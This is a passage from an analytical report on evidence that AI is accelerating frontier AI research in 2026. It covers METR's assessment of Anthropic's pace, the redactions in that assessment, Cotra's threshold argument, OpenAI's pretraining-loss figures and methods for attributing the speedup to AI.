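A threshold for pace also covers the possibility that AI greatly accelerates research before it can fully automate it. METR (2026) raised this possibility as an objection in its review of Anthropic's February survey about replacing researchers, which had left it out.

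In April, Anthropic reasoned that it was far from doubling its pace of progress, because it thought this would take about ten times the productivity uplift it had observed.

The August risk report, which covers the period up to 15 July, still placed Anthropic below the threshold. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal benchmarks were becoming less able to measure its models' capabilities.

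Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was a factor of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators.

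The public statement that research was not yet going twice as fast was accurate but not very informative. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The August statement is therefore weaker evidence against a large acceleration than its public wording suggests.

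In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic is liable to its investors, so it has a reason to warn them early. That may partly explain why the wording had changed since August, but the measured pace had also risen.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them measurements from both main stages of training and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the assessment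 quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR relied on these records and conversations. It did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

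METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a result that a program or a language model can grade. The team said it would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

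### The trend in benchmark scores

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could start using it. From October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that, according to METR, most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The public scores are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's conclusion of about two also depends on the evidence it could not publish.

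A broad index can also miss gains in models' ability to do research. In July, Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2, which the company never intended to release. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

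Including models from all developers in the same analysis lowers the acceleration to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores are too low, Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than it appears.

Another explanation is that Anthropic sped up later than other companies, but for the same reason. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this first acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's trend changed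 by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be a later effect of large-scale reinforcement learning.

This is a serious possibility, since nobody credits AI agents with the 2024 acceleration. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it believes that AI explains most of the faster pace by October 2026. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, because a lasting change in training methods and growing help from AI could produce much the same trend.

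Whether progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the type of benchmark. In its earlier study of whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Companies had not focused their training on such conditions, which may be why progress there continued at its earlier pace.

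### A one-time jump or a faster pace

Much of the rise in 2026 came with Mythos Preview, part of a new and larger class of Anthropic models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model may have used more computing power than expected from the earlier trend. If so, the jump could be temporary, with progress slowing again as compute returned to trend.

The unreleased models make it much less likely that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, which one could argue from the public models alone. Mowshowitz notes that adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

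A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph in several ways. One version, with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matches the scores quite well. Assuming that the new model took ten weeks to start speeding up research raises that figure to 1.69.

The choice between these lines makes a modest difference over the next year. The recent trend is about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, and a slope 1.63 times as steep would give roughly 25 points over the next year instead of 29. Over a longer period, whether the slope keeps rising matters more. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, which would mean that it was still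 accelerating.

But these trends are fitted to a few noisy points and may not be real. The models other than Mythos rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. If both trends continued, the other models would soon overtake the Mythos models, so at least one trend has to change. dprkay suggests that the smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos, but accepts that the pattern could be noise.

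### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. AI's factor would be about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the acceleration, and about 2.1 with the high figure of 3.

METR was confident in ruling out one rival cause, that Anthropic had begun increasing its training compute faster than before. Most of the public evidence for AI's role comes from staff. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

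According to METR, AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen signs that it might soon. The acceleration METR describes therefore comes mainly from people working with AI.

METR's finding covers training compute, which goes into the models themselves. It does not show how much compute researchers had for experiments, which test ideas that may improve the models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers get faster, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute because they can test more ideas. Accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

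Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, shows how this could happen. If labor and compute for experiments are both twice what the earlier trends would have produced, research goes twice as fast. Doubling labor alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, which is 46% of the gain.

This argument from incentives does not establish how much experiment compute Anthropic added. The size of AI's share also depends on whether one credits AI with any extra compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster. The distinction matters to Tadepalli because, in that case, a rule that limited compute for experiments would slow progress even if it left the company's AI tools alone.

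### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

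The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see the analysis behind this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

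The hidden evidence may point to a larger acceleration than the public scores do. Some readers inferred that it must, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. At least one redaction hides a cause other than AI, a "non-AI factor" that an Anthropic researcher gives as their preferred explanation in a passage dprkay quotes from the assessment.

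METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. This makes wishful thinking less likely. However, METR depends on companies for access and admits that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. The assessment is better evidence than a statement by Anthropic alone, but other researchers cannot reanalyse it as they did the data from METR's trials.

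### Cotra's argument that the threshold has been crossed

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, because its pace of progress has about doubled and AI is probably the main reason.

This is a reasonable reading, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. The reading is weaker on whether the pace doubled, since an estimate of 1.9 with wide uncertainty is close enough to two to defend either answer. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow during that baseline period, its pace over the past year is less than double the fastest rate it had sustained.

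Cotra then estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup. She also assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally to research, so the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or about 4 to 9 times.

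Sustaining the faster pace takes even more serial labor acceleration, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in human staff once made up for this, but it has not accelerated along with progress. Cotra therefore estimates that perhaps 10x is needed today, though she calls this very uncertain.

Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff report almost the same number as her estimate. In an informal Slack poll in October, where people voted with emoji, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. That is three times the figure from the March poll, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The match with Cotra's estimate may be a coincidence, since a small change in her assumptions changes the estimate a lot. For instance, if experiment compute had doubled relative to its trend, her square rule would require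 only a twofold labor speedup, instead of a fourfold one, to double the rate of algorithmic progress.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

The result depends on how much the pace rises with each further advance. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It gives the time a company that starts at twice its old pace would need to make further progress that would have taken four years at the old pace.

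| Pace during each of the four "old years" | Total time |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 24 months |
| Rises by one each time (2, 3, 4, 5) | 15.4 months |
| Doubles each time (2, 4, 8, 16) | 11.3 months |

If the pace kept doubling like this, the company could make any amount of progress in less than 12 months, so the pattern would have to break at some point. If the pace stayed at 2, there would be no explosion. One year of scores, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.9, is not enough to determine which row is closest to the truth.

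The cost of using AI could slow the compounding. dprkay cites OpenAI data in which token use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of this, spending could double only a few more times before it became hard to afford, unless OpenAI got more useful work from each token.

Still, the assessment is a reason to expect faster automation than many forecasters previously did. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and even the middle of METR's range is well above that. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the share of research that Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. That trend is less informative than the capability scores, because Anthropic's share depends on a threshold.

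### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI published figures for a different measure, pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies pretrain a model to predict text before they apply reinforcement learning. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. Pachocki proposed that companies use this measure for shared safety standards, and acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

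The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the text that came next.

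Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is a large change, but OpenAI's models did not begin to improve seven times as fast overall. The same fall in loss may not produce the same gain in ability at every level, and the measure leaves out everything after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

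Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss. Open-weight models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). The share may differ at OpenAI and Anthropic, but loss evidently measures only part of progress.

The slow early period was also uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, a drop that would have taken more than three and a half years at the average rate of 0.022 a year. Progress must therefore have been very slow on average for some time after GPT-4. Comparing 2026 with that slower period makes the acceleration look larger than comparing 2026 with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

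### Two years of research arriving at once

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offered an explanation for the sudden change that does not require AI to have accelerated the research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026, it solved the problem with a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI could then apply its backlog of ideas and use computing power it had not been able to use well before. On this account, one or more larger training runs followed over the next five or six months.

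The loss began to fall faster at about the time Spud appeared, which fits this explanation. The slow progress after GPT-4 fits too, because coding agents were barely available in 2024 and can have contributed little to that year's research. gw does not insist that the explanation is right, but calls it the hypothesis that other hypotheses have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

AI could still have contributed a lot under this explanation. Agents may have helped OpenAI find the faults in its training process, or combine old ideas that people had failed to make work together. Brockman's remark dates the research but doesn't show whether people or AI solved the final problems.

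If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow in future models once the old ideas and the spare compute run out. If AI is producing new improvements at a growing rate, the fast decline should continue for longer. A slowdown would not prove the backlog explanation, though, because each further reduction in loss tends to require much more compute than the last.

OpenAI could give a quicker answer by releasing the training compute behind each of the 13 models. Suppose the loss fell from 0.85 to 0.76, and the old training method with the new amount of compute would have reached 0.80. Larger runs would then explain 0.05 of the fall, and better methods the remaining 0.04. Dates for the main improvements would show how many had gone unused since 2024. Records of who proposed, implemented and tested each one would help estimate AI's contribution to the rest.

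Figures from another company also help, because it is unlikely to have had the same backlog at the same time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining loss on 4 December, and it too has fallen over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so an acceleration that came mainly from reinforcement learning would not appear in either company's curve.

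### Comparing progress with self-reports and trials

Measuring the progress of a company's models avoids several problems with self-reports and trials. Nobody has to work without AI, and the models' scores don't depend on researchers' estimates of their own speed. The scores also reflect all of the company's work, including the review, coordination and waiting for chips that a trial with two-hour tasks leaves out. Anthropic's staff can be right that they are 12 times as fast even if its models improve twice as fast, because staff speed is only one of the inputs to progress.

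For the same reason, the scores are not very useful for checking how much faster the staff are. By Greenblatt's conversion, 45 times the code would make AI progress about 2.2 times as fast, or 1.7 times after Rush's discounts. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both estimates, so it doesn't help choose between them.

A trial compares work with and without AI, but Anthropic has only one history, in which computing power, staff and the use of AI all grew together. Many ways of dividing the credit among them fit that history equally well. Even complete data would leave some ambiguity, because the inputs multiply one another. In the example where labor and experiment compute both doubled, AI's share of the gain has two correct values, depending on the question asked. Adding the labor first gives AI 46% of the gain, while removing the extra labor from the final state lowers the speed from 2 to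 1.37, a loss of 63% of the gain.

The contribution of human ideas is even harder to isolate. A researcher may have had an idea in 2024 and dropped it because testing it would have taken a month. If an agent tests it in an afternoon in 2026 and it works, the improvement needed both the researcher and the agent, and a benchmark score does not show how much each contributed.

A company could learn more by randomly giving some research teams last year's model for a month, fixing every team's compute budget, and comparing how much each team improved the same training process. METR ran a similar pilot with two Anthropic models, but it used individuals and a single eight-hour task. In the company experiment, teams with the older model might fall behind on real work, and a month would be too short to show which ideas proved useful a year later.
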